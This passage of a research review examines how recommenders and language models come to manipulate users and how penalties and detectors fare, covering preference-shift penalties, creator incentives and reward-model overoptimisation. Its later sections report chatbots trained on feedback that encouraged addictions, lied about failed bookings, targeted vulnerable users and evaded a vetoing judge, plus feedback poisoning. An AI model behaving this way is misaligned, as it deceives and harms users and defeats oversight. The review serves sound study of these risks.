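The index t numbers the recommendation steps, xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ is her preferences at that step under the recommender being tested, and vₜ is what her preferences would have been under the safe shift. The dot is the dot product, E is the average over possible runs, and Σ is the sum over all steps. D is large when users choose things they like now but would not have liked without the recommender's influence.

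The recommender is then trained to maximise engagement minus the two distances:

Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ] − ν₁D(u₀) − ν₂D(n)

u₀ is the user's initial preferences, n is her natural preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ are penalty weights. Substituting the formula for D gives

Σₜ E[(1 − ν₁ − ν₂)(xₜ · uₜ) + ν₁(xₜ · u₀) + ν₂(xₜ · nₜ)]

In effect, the penalty means that each chosen item is scored by the user's current, initial and natural preferences. The experiments weighted all three equally, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third each. If ν₁ and ν₂ added up to more than 1, the system would be rewarded for recommending items that users currently dislike.

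For example, suppose a user started out interested only in science, (1, 0), and now likes only celebrity news, (0, 1). With random recommendations, she would have ended up at (0.8, 0.6). The recommender can get her to choose either a piece of celebrity gossip or a profile of a famous physicist, which mixes both topics.

| | Gossip (0, 1) | Profile (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Value by current preferences | 1.0 | 0.6 |
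| Value by initial preferences | 0 | 0.8 |
| Value by natural preferences | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.6 | 2.4 |

A system that maximises engagement would recommend the gossip, while the penalised system would recommend the profile.

### What the simulation found

The table shows total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. The recommenders trained directly on the simulated users and were scored using those users' true preferences.

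| | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Short-sighted, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement (current preferences) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Judged by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Judged by natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement by moving users towards one small region of possible preferences. Their choices there had almost no value under their initial preferences and negative value under their natural preferences. The short-sighted system moved users the same way, but less strongly.

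The penalty raised the long-horizon system's combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 but cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but Facebook turned down a demotion that reduced sessions by an unreported amount. A platform that now uses a short-sighted system would lose less engagement, about 8%.

The penalised long-horizon system also served users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). This makes D(u₀) negative, so D isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. It also suggests the penalty was strong enough to make the system favour what people used to like over what they like now.

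### Training on the user model alone

A platform can't directly observe its users' true preferences, and letting an unfinished system experiment on users would be risky. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained long-horizon recommenders entirely on the learned user model, then tested them on the simulated users.

| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, true | 6.40 | 5.48 |
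| Combined score, true | 3.36 | 15.52 |
| Combined score, estimated by the user model | 7.17 | 15.15 |

The penalised system did nearly as well as the one trained on the simulated users themselves, and the user model's estimate of the penalised system's score was close. However, the model's estimate of the unpenalised system's combined score was more than twice the true value. On natural preferences alone, it estimated that system's score at +1.48, when the true score was −1.83. The model still ranked the two systems correctly, but a platform that used it to check a single recommender could have missed serious steering.

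A likely reason is that the unpenalised system took users into situations that were rare in the training data. Half of the records in the researchers' dataset came from a recommender that showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time, so the model had good information about the effects of random recommendations. Real platforms probably have huge amounts of data on feeds ranked by engagement but very little on random ones, which would make natural preferences hard to estimate.

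The researchers also had to make an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Their estimates were still good when this assumption was somewhat wrong, but got worse with larger errors. If a real user stops clicking on cooking videos, she may like cooking less or just have less free time, and clicks alone may not show which.

### How much the combined score can show

The combined score is the sum of the same three values that the penalised system was trained to maximise, so it is unsurprising that this system scored higher than one trained on engagement alone. Seznam.cz had a similar problem when it used one clickbait classifier both to set the penalty and to measure success. The increase from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked, but not that users were better off, since the simulated users had no well-being apart from these scores.

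Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that steering users would be rewarded. Preferences lay on a circle, and most users started near 130°. Users chose more consistently as their preferences approached 80° or 270°, where β, the measure of consistency, reached 1 and 4 respectively. More consistent users are easier to satisfy, so a long-horizon system could gain a lot by moving everyone towards 270°. The researchers acknowledge that not all real settings would reward steering like this. The simulated users also had to choose something at every step, whereas real people can close the app.

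### Is a random feed natural?

Ideally, natural preferences would be the ones people develop when they can see everything on offer and have time to consider it. Random recommendations are a practical substitute, because they at least stop the recommender from choosing what people see. But they influence people too, and in the simulation they moved users' preferences from around 130° towards 80°.

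On a real platform, a random feed would reflect whatever people upload. If spammers posted half of all videos, a user's "natural" preferences would be the ones she developed by watching a feed that was half spam. People without a recommender also find videos by searching, following creators they like and taking suggestions from friends, rather than by watching at random.

Using initial preferences as a baseline also penalises the system for helping people learn. If the user in the earlier example had started with gossip and come to love physics, the numbers in the table would be the same, so the penalised system would recommend the celebrity profile instead of physics articles. The formula doesn't distinguish an interest she is glad to have discovered from one she will regret.

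Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders, and they don't want a system that tries to keep people from changing. They combine several imperfect measures, hoping the result will be reasonable under each. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues are more pessimistic about finding a good objective. They point out that a system that serves Bob's initial preferences would keep showing him conspiracy theories if he already believed them when he joined. They compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve, and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice.

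### Removing the incentive instead of penalising the shift

A platform could also train its recommender so that the system gains nothing by changing users, without penalising changes that happen anyway. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) do this for "delicate" parts of the world, meaning things that are easy to manipulate and where the right outcome is hard to specify, such as a person's political beliefs.

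Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that has to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary system learns to push the person into a river. They calculate the reward as if the person were still standing there, whatever the robot does. Pushing no longer increases the reward, so the robot takes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the robot will use the short way.

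For a recommender, this means judging recommendations by a default set of preferences, such as those users started with or those they would have had under random recommendations. The system gets no credit for clicks it gains by changing users' interests. The last two terms of the 2022 paper's penalised objective work in nearly the same way, but the objective also includes a term for current engagement, so some incentive to steer users remains.

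Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. All three slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but none stopped it. Simulated people become more interested in whatever they see, so an accurate recommender strengthens their existing interests even if it gains nothing by doing so. Even random recommendations caused some change.

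The method is therefore safe only if users are "stable", meaning that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely to do so in a harmful way. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and hear from many sides. But they also describe a case where this fails. If the content that most interests a user would also radicalise him, a recommender designed only to interest him will radicalise him as a side effect. A penalty on the shift itself could catch this if the user model predicted the shift.

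Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a more practical objection to judging recommendations by fixed preferences. If a user becomes interested in politics on her own, for instance because she has joined a campaign, the system will keep recommending what she liked before. To fix this, a platform would have to separate changes it caused from changes it didn't, which is the problem natural preference shifts were meant to solve.

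### Testing on real people

All of these experiments used simulated users, so they show that a recommender can benefit from learning to steer users under certain assumptions, but not how much real recommenders steer them. The method in the 2022 paper needs only records of recommendations and choices, which every large platform has. A company could train a user model on data from one ranker and check whether the model predicts what people choose under another. This would test the model's predictions of behaviour, but not its estimates of preferences, which nobody can observe directly.

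Outside researchers can rarely run such a test. Carroll and colleagues note in their review of definitions of manipulation that deployed recommenders are hard to study without their owners' permission, which owners seldom give when the findings could damage their reputation. The studies on X, Facebook and Reddit avoided this obstacle by using browser extensions, and they measured changes in people by asking how they felt about their political opponents. But surveys before and after an experiment can't supply a penalty for every recommendation, so penalising changes in the user depends heavily on the user model.

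## How creators respond to a penalty on gaming

In most of the experiments described so far, creators had little reason to change what they posted. If a platform penalised clickbait for everyone, publishers would have a reason to change their headlines, and the results might no longer hold.

Researchers often study how creators respond to a penalty with game theory, which analyses situations where each person's best choice depends on what others do. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) built a game-theoretic model in *Clickbait vs. Quality*.

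### A game between creators

Each creator makes one item and chooses how much to invest in its quality, q, and how many gaming tricks to use, g. Quality might mean careful fact-checking, and tricks might mean sensational wording. Both increase engagement, but users gain from quality and lose from tricks. In the paper's simplest example:

- engagement = q + g
- creator's cost = q + γg
- user's benefit = q − g/t + α

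Here γ is the effort that tricks take relative to quality. It is below 1, so creators can gain engagement with less effort through tricks than through quality. The parameter t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the benefit of an item that took no effort.

The platform shows each user the item with the most engagement, leaving out items that would make the user worse off. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows their item and nothing if it doesn't, but pays the cost either way.

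Suppose there are two creators, t is 1, α is 0 and γ is 0.5. The user's benefit is then q − g, so the user rejects any item with more tricks than quality. A unit of tricks adds as much engagement as a unit of quality at half the cost. Creators therefore use as many tricks as the user will accept, so g equals q and an item of quality q costs 1.5q.

In equilibrium, where neither creator can gain by changing plans alone, both choose their quality at random, because no single level is stable. If both chose 0.4, each would win half the time, and either could win every time by going slightly higher. But if they outbid each other until an item cost 1, each would still win only half the time and would lose money. Competition pushes profits to zero, so an item's chance of winning must equal its cost. An item of quality 0.4, for example, costs 0.6 and wins 60% of the time.

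This holds if each creator's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2/3. The platform shows the better of the two items, which has an average quality of 0.44. Users gain nothing from it because the tricks exactly cancel out the quality. Real creators don't choose their effort at random, but the result can also describe a market in which some creators work much harder than others.

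### Better items have more tricks

In this example, the items with the highest quality also have the most tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and tricks rise together whenever users are alike and tricks take some effort to make. Tricks put users off, so only a creator who has worked on quality can use many of them without losing users.

A classifier that measured tricks perfectly would therefore give its highest scores to the best items, and the penalty would fall most heavily on them until creators changed their behaviour.

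Immorlica and colleagues tested the prediction with data from the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, in which people rated tweets from their own feeds. They measured tricks by the author's anger, rated from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of likes. The table shows the rank correlations between the two.

| | Twitter's ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.13 | 0.09 |
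| Political tweets | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Other tweets | 0.05 | 0.00 (not significant) |

The correlations have the predicted sign but are weak, and they would be poor evidence for the model even if strong. Likes are a form of engagement, so if anger attracts likes, the two will rise together whatever the quality of the tweets. A better test would compare anger with a measure of quality that doesn't depend on popularity, such as fact-checkers' ratings.

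*Ranking by engagement* (2023) describes a very different pattern on real platforms, where the content with the highest predicted engagement often scores badly on measures of quality, as with clickbait, scams and misinformation. One likely reason for the conflict is that Immorlica and colleagues' model assumes users can judge an item's quality and tricks before they open it, which they acknowledge is a simplification. If people have to click on an article to discover that it is empty, its publisher can use many tricks without offering any quality. The simplification matters a lot for manipulation, which usually works because people don't notice it.

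### Costlier tricks, lower quality

One might expect quality to improve if tricks became more expensive. In the model, it gets worse:

| Cost of tricks (γ) | Highest quality a creator chooses | Average quality consumed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

A creator will never spend more than 1, the value of being shown. Because the platform still ranks by engagement, creators need tricks to compete. When tricks cost more, creators have less left to spend on quality.

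Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game them. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* that X's publication of its code in August 2026 quickly led to posting advice. This supports the claim that openness makes gaming easier, but not that creators then put the effort they save into quality.

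The result also depends on users being alike. If they differ widely in their tolerance for tricks, each creator aims at one group and invests little, because that audience is small. With ten sufficiently different groups and tricks that take no effort, the average quality consumed can be 0.1 or less, compared with 0.67 if the platform ranked by quality. Ranking by quality can also produce more engagement in such cases, although a platform can't observe quality directly.

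### When a random feed is better

Suppose items made without effort have some value to users, so α is 0.5 instead of 0. If the platform chose at random among acceptable items, creators would gain nothing from quality or tricks, so they would invest in neither. Users would get a benefit of 0.5.

With engagement ranking and γ at 0.5, the average quality consumed is 0.28, but the average benefit to users is only about 0.01. Users see better items than in the random feed but are worse off, because competition leads creators to add tricks until almost all of the benefit is gone. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking always does worse than random ranking if users are alike and α is positive. If α is zero or negative, users get no benefit under either ranking. When users differ, either ranking can be better.

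On a real platform, a random feed might consist largely of spam, so α could well be negative. The comparison is more useful as a warning against measuring only quality. In this version of the example, raising γ from 0 to nearly 1 lowers average quality but slightly raises users' benefit, from 0 to about 0.04. The case for making tricks easy therefore leaves out the harm they do.

### Adding a classifier to the model

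Immorlica and colleagues don't include a penalty, but their example can be extended to show when one would work. Suppose that α is 0, as in the first version, and γ is 0.2. If a classifier measures tricks perfectly and the platform ranks items by q + g − λg, a unit of tricks adds only 1 − λ to the ranking score. Creators will then use tricks only if 1 − λ is greater than γ, which here means λ is below 0.8.

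With λ at 0.7, nothing changes, because tricks still earn creators more than they cost. Creators still use as many as users accept, and the items stay in the same order. With λ at 0.9, tricks cost more than they earn, so creators compete on quality alone. The average quality consumed rises from 0.56 to 0.67, and users keep all of that benefit.

Suppose creators can reword their tricks to evade the classifier, at an extra cost of 0.3 per unit. Disguised tricks cost 0.5 per unit in total and escape the penalty, so creators use them. In effect, the penalty has raised γ from 0.2 to 0.5. Average quality falls to 0.44, lower than with no penalty, and users again gain nothing. If disguise added 0.9 instead, tricks would cost more than quality and creators would give them up.

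So a strong penalty helps in this model only if evading it is hard enough. This also limits the argument for openness. If evasion is hard because creators don't know what triggers the classifier, publishing the classifier could stop the penalty from working.

### Weights that are hard to game

A platform can also choose engagement weights with gaming in mind. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli and colleagues compare behaviours such as clicks and shares on three criteria:

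- Value-faithfulness is how much more likely users are to show the behaviour towards an item they value than towards one they don't.
- Strategy-robustness is how expensive it is for producers to increase the behaviour artificially.
- Noise is how much the platform's predictions of the behaviour vary because it has limited data.

In their model, two producers compete for one user, who values one item more than the other. The platform wants to rank the better item first. The best weight for each behaviour is proportional to

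value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction

Suppose shares have a value-faithfulness of 3 and a variance of 6, while clicks score 1 on both. The ratios of faithfulness to variance are 0.5 for shares and 1 for clicks, so clicks should get twice the weight of shares, even though shares are a better indicator of what the user values. With these weights, the better item ranks first 87% of the time. If the platform ignored noise and gave shares three times the weight of clicks, the figure would be 83%.

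Strategy-robustness does not appear in the formula. Both producers face the same costs, so they put the same effort into gaming and their efforts cancel out. The user sees the same ranking as they would without gaming, but the producers have wasted their effort, so they would prefer more weight on behaviours that are hard to game.

Users still have reason to care about gaming. The model treats an item's value as fixed, so gaming can't make it worse, but in the model of Immorlica and colleagues, tricks directly harm users. The producers' efforts would also stop cancelling out if the producer of the worse item were better at writing clickbait.

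Milli and colleagues tested the formula on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They treated the "love" reaction as a sign of value and estimated the value-faithfulness of the other reactions from their correlation with it. They used each month's data in 2017 to set weights for ranking the next month's most viewed links. The resulting rankings had more value by this measure than rankings that used Facebook's weights or ignored noise. They also contained less misinformation and more links to reliable sites, though the formula did not optimise for either.

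This is encouraging evidence about noise, but it doesn't test robustness. The publishers had written their posts for Facebook's old weights. If Facebook had switched to the new ones, which favoured "love" and "wow", publishers could have started asking for those reactions instead.

Robustness is also the hardest of the three criteria to measure, because creators take time to adapt and learn from each other. Milli and colleagues suggest asking the creators themselves. When YouTube began to favour watch time over views, it warned creators that many of their existing tactics, such as making videos shorter, might backfire.

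### A dashboard that can't tell evasion from success

In the earlier pool of 1,000 candidate posts, the classifier catches 80% of the 100 manipulative posts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The manipulative posts it misses are six times as likely as harmless ones to reach the top.

Suppose creators reword their posts until recall falls to 40%. The platform's dashboard reports the share of candidates that the same classifier flags. The last column shows what would happen if recall stayed at 80% and creators instead replaced half of their manipulative posts with harmless ones.

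| | Before | Creators reword posts | Creators manipulate less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative candidates | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 45 | 45 | 48 |
| Dashboard: share of candidates flagged | 12.5% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Manipulative share of the feed | 12% | 30% | 6% |

The dashboard shows an improvement of about a third in both cases, although the manipulative share of the feed has halved in one and more than doubled in the other. Checking the flagged posts by hand would do little to distinguish the two cases, since slightly under half of the flags are correct in both. The cases differ in the posts the classifier did not flag.

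Seznam.cz also measured its results with the same classifier that set the penalty. In a short test, this carried little risk of hiding evasion, but the risk would grow if Seznam.cz kept doing it after a full launch.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to have people label a fresh random sample of what users see. A platform would need only about 80 posts before and 80 after to detect a rise from 12% to 30%. Detecting a rise from 12% to 14% would take about 4,400 posts in each sample, or 22,000 judgements per sample if five people rated each post, as in the clickbait contest. The platform would have to repeat this for every language and format it cares about, and raters may miss the same subtle manipulation that fools other readers.

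The platform can also audit the feed with a second measure that isn't used in ranking, such as a classifier trained on different labels. Suppose this classifier has a recall of 60% and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts. When creators reword their posts to evade the first classifier, the share of the feed that the second one flags rises from 12% to 21%, which should alert the platform. But if the new wording also cuts the second classifier's recall to 30%, that share stays at about 12%. The platform also has to avoid using the second measure to choose between rankers, because creators and engineers would then start to optimise for it too.

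Retraining the classifier on new examples can restore its recall until creators adapt again. If recall returns to 80% at the start of each month and falls steadily to 40% by the end, manipulative posts make up about 22% of the feed on average. Weekly retraining would reduce that to about 15% if creators adapted at the same speed, but would take roughly four times as much labelling. Milli and colleagues note that periodic retraining is a common response to strategic behaviour but not always the best one.

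Penalties on whole accounts, such as Facebook's demotion of Pages, can make even a weak classifier useful. Suppose a platform penalises any account with at least five flags on its last 20 posts. If the classifier has 40% recall and its errors are independent, the rule would catch about 95% of accounts that post only manipulative material, but only about 10% of accounts that manipulate in one post out of four. It would also penalise about 2,500 of every million honest accounts, and each would lose reach on everything it posts.

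Platforms can also penalise accounts by cutting their income. In July 2026, X began using Grok to remove accounts from its revenue-sharing programme if they ask for engagement, according to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026). This weakens the motive for gaming without changing the feed directly, but it doesn't deter people who post for political influence or earn their money elsewhere.

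### Have creators changed their style?

Creators adapt in the models, and older testimony suggests that they also adapt in practice. According to a leaked Facebook document that Milli and colleagues quote, political parties in Europe felt that the 2018 ranking change had forced them to be more negative, which led them into more extreme policy positions. But the parties were responding to a reward for engagement rather than a penalty, and the document reports what they said without comparing their posts before and after the change.

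Platforms introduced many new rules in 2025 and 2026 that could have provided better evidence of how creators respond. Verdict's *X’s monetisation overhaul will hit aggregators and clickbait hard* lists several. In April 2025, Meta said it would reduce the reach of Facebook accounts that post spam, such as posts with misleading captions, and in July it announced measures against accounts that reuse other people's content. YouTube tightened its payment rules the same month, including those on misleading thumbnails. In April 2026, X cut payments to accounts that included those putting "BREAKING" on nearly every post. Verdict predicts that clickbait business models will become less viable, but gives no data on what creators did.

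*YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content* (Hutchinson, October 2026) reports a ranking change that will also reduce the reach of accounts that collect other people's videos. The change is too recent for anyone to know how creators will respond.

Individual creators describe changing their style to suit ranking systems. In The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend* (2026), a writer on disinformation lists the formats she has tried, from whispered voice-overs to videos set to trending music. She also asked AI tools to write opening lines and found the results almost always inaccurate and inflammatory. She says she still refuses to write clickbait. This is one creator's account, and it isn't tied to a particular ranking change. Creators who do use clickbait also have less reason to write about it.

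In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that researchers should study how people learn from ranking what to post, as well as how ranking affects readers. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare creators' posts before and after a penalty on manipulation.

A platform could test how publishers respond to the penalty by applying it to a random half of them and asking raters, who don't know which half is which, to label posts from both. The comparison would be imperfect because publishers compete for the same places in the feed. If the penalty pushed half of them down, the others would get more reach and might post more clickbait, which would make the penalty look more effective than it was. Applying the penalty to one language at a time would reduce this problem, but publishers in different languages may also change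 their style for unrelated reasons, such as an election.

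## What happens when a model is trained against a manipulation detector

Creators who want to evade a classifier usually have to guess what triggers it, whereas the training process for a language model scores thousands of the model's texts and makes the kinds that score well more likely. If the scores contain errors, training tends to produce texts that exploit them, even if nobody intends it to.

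Researchers have measured this effect fairly precisely for scores that predict which answers people prefer. There is much less evidence about scores for manipulation.

### The score rises while quality falls

Developers often fine-tune chatbots with a reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict which of two responses people will prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied what happens when developers optimise too hard for this prediction.

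Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on its choices. They then optimised responses for one of these models' scores (the proxy) and scored the results with the gold model (the true score).

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n selection generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring responses. With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas describe the true score:

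- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the average true score minus the original model's average. The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the responses from those the original model would produce. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which Seznam.cz used to keep its reinforcement-learning recommender close to the old one. α sets how fast the true score improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation works against it. Researchers estimate α and β from data separately for each method.

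In best-of-n selection, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is ln 1,000 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.3.

| Responses to choose from (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Average true score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.66 |
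| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.16 |

The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), which here means choosing from about 43 responses. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000 well. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation against them did less damage. More training data also helped, but less predictably. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of training data, so a platform can't use their results to calculate how many labels it needs.

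Gao and colleagues think the true score falls mainly because of responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better in that data, but a reward model that learns "longer is better" will also reward answers that are far too long. Random errors alone would not make the true score fall. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, and the two follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true score.

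One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its true score was 0.48. Of 100 answers, the proxy's top choice described a tornado and had a true score of −0.34. Of 30,000, the top choice described a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge. A single question may not follow the curves, which are averages over many questions, and even the "true" score is another model's estimate.

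The problem also occurs when models are trained without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences.

### A feed as best-of-n selection

A recommender that shows the top post out of n candidates also performs a kind of best-of-n selection. With 1,000 candidates, this selection amounts to 5.9 nats. Filling a feed of 35 from the same pool selects less strongly, at roughly 3.2 nats for an average post, about the same as choosing the best of 65.

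The formula assumes that the n candidates are independent samples from one source, but posts come from many authors, and the platform has already selected them for this user. If 900 of the 1,000 candidates were copies of one viral post, the ranker would be choosing from only 101 distinct posts. If instead every author had published the best of 50 drafts according to the same score, the top post would be the best of 50,000 drafts, for which the formula gives 9.8 nats.

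Nobody has measured α and β for a feed either. The curves are still a reason to expect that a penalty could help at moderate strength and do harm when a platform relies on it too heavily, but a platform can't use them to work out the strength at which the harm begins.

### Training a chatbot on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a direct test of training with a manipulation detector. The researchers trained chatbots to earn good ratings from simulated users, then tested whether a second model could keep manipulation out of the training data.

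They created four situations:

- A user tells a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling or drinking.
- A user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool always fails.
- A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their own views.

The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available model that already had safety training. The same model also simulated the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10, except that GPT-4o mini did the rating in conversations about trying something harmful. Williams and colleagues treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, so 160 conversations gave 10 good and 10 bad examples. They trained the chatbot on these examples, collected new conversations and repeated this until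 the ratings stopped improving.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged users' addictions, and in one case told a pharmacist how to take medication from work unnoticed. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

The instructions made this outcome more likely. They told the booking chatbot that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it, and they told the simulated users that they disliked errors. The experiment therefore shows that ratings can teach a chatbot to deceive, but not how often this would happen with real users.

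### Targeting a small minority

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths, so Williams and colleagues split the users into two groups. "Gameable" users wanted the chatbot to approve of a harmful habit, and the others wanted it to discourage the habit. The chatbot also saw notes about each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on its advice.

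Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to use arbitrary clues, treating people who liked red as gameable when the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

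This kind of targeting is hard to detect with averages. A random sample of 80 conversations would include only one or two with gameable users. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data made these tests even less informative. The examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data.

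A recommender typically has a much longer record of each user than these short notes. If some users respond well to manipulative posts, the recommender could learn to identify them without any label for vulnerability.

### What the vetoes changed

Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried four designs:

- a short prompt that asked whether the chatbot's replies were harmful
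- a long list of principles to check the replies against
- a harm rating from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
- the short prompt again, but with vetoed conversations used as bad examples instead of discarded

Only the last design trains the chatbot directly against the judge. The other three remove vetoed conversations from the training data, so the chatbot learns only from those that remain.

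The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no design was best in every case, and combining the last two didn't give the full benefits of both. The vetoes fell short in two different ways.

In the therapy and political conversations, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. In a blog post, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the team suggests that it extrapolated from milder examples. Suppose a user wants to spend his savings on a watch and rates three replies:

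| Reply (invented) | User's rating | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's look at your budget first." | 4 | Keep |
| "You've worked hard, and it's your money." | 7 | Keep |
| "Buy it, and don't tell your wife." | 9 | Veto |

The chatbot never trains on the third reply, but it can learn from the first two that more approval gets a higher rating. In the therapy conversations, the judge eventually vetoed almost everything the chatbot wrote. The limit of 2 out of 5 was already strict, since it was about the chatbot's level of harm before training.

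The judge would have been more useful here as a filter on the finished chatbot, because it could have blocked most of the harmful replies before users saw them. If the filter blocked nearly all of a therapy chatbot's replies, the chatbot would be useless, but its developers would notice the problem.

In the booking conversations, the veto stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about failed bookings. Instead, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The judge often missed this, even though it could see the failed tool calls and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. It also missed much of the subtle persuasion in the conversations about trying something harmful.

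GPT-4o mini produced most of the harm measurements as well as the vetoes. The measurements detected the new booking tactic because one of their prompts was specifically about whether the chatbot was discouraging the user from booking. A developer could add that check to the veto prompt, but the chatbot might then learn a third tactic that neither prompt covers. Models trained against other kinds of monitor have also sometimes learned to evade them.

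The models in this experiment are weak by current standards. A better judge would probably catch more of the subtle persuasion, though a better chatbot might also persuade more subtly. No one seems to have published a direct replication with newer models.

### Models that write for an audience

A ranker can only choose among existing posts, whereas a language model can write new ones to score well. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write social media posts about news articles. For each article, a model wrote two posts, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the winning posts and, in a second version, also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

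| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning posts | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Qwen, winning posts and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, winning posts | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Llama, winning posts and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasise that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. But Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training, though still more than Qwen's. Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly more common with both models but remained below 2%. The social media results are therefore mixed, whereas every measure of harm rose when the same models wrote sales pitches and election messages.

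The simulated readers may also differ from real ones. El and Zou checked this only for sales pitches, where people preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. They did not include a penalty for manipulation, so the experiment can't show whether one would have prevented the rise in disinformation.

Some recommenders already generate text, such as the push notifications at Kuaishou. *Rec-R1* (2025) describes a way to train a language model with reinforcement learning, using the recommender's response to the model's output as the reward. Earlier, Jeong and colleagues trained a model to write factual, personal and appealing film recommendations using a fixed reward model, which *Rec-R1* criticises as open to exploitation. Live feedback stays up to date, but if it consists of clicks, the model can still learn to write clickbait.

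Users can exploit such training too. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to spread false information through a model's answers.

### Limits, ensembles and held-out detectors

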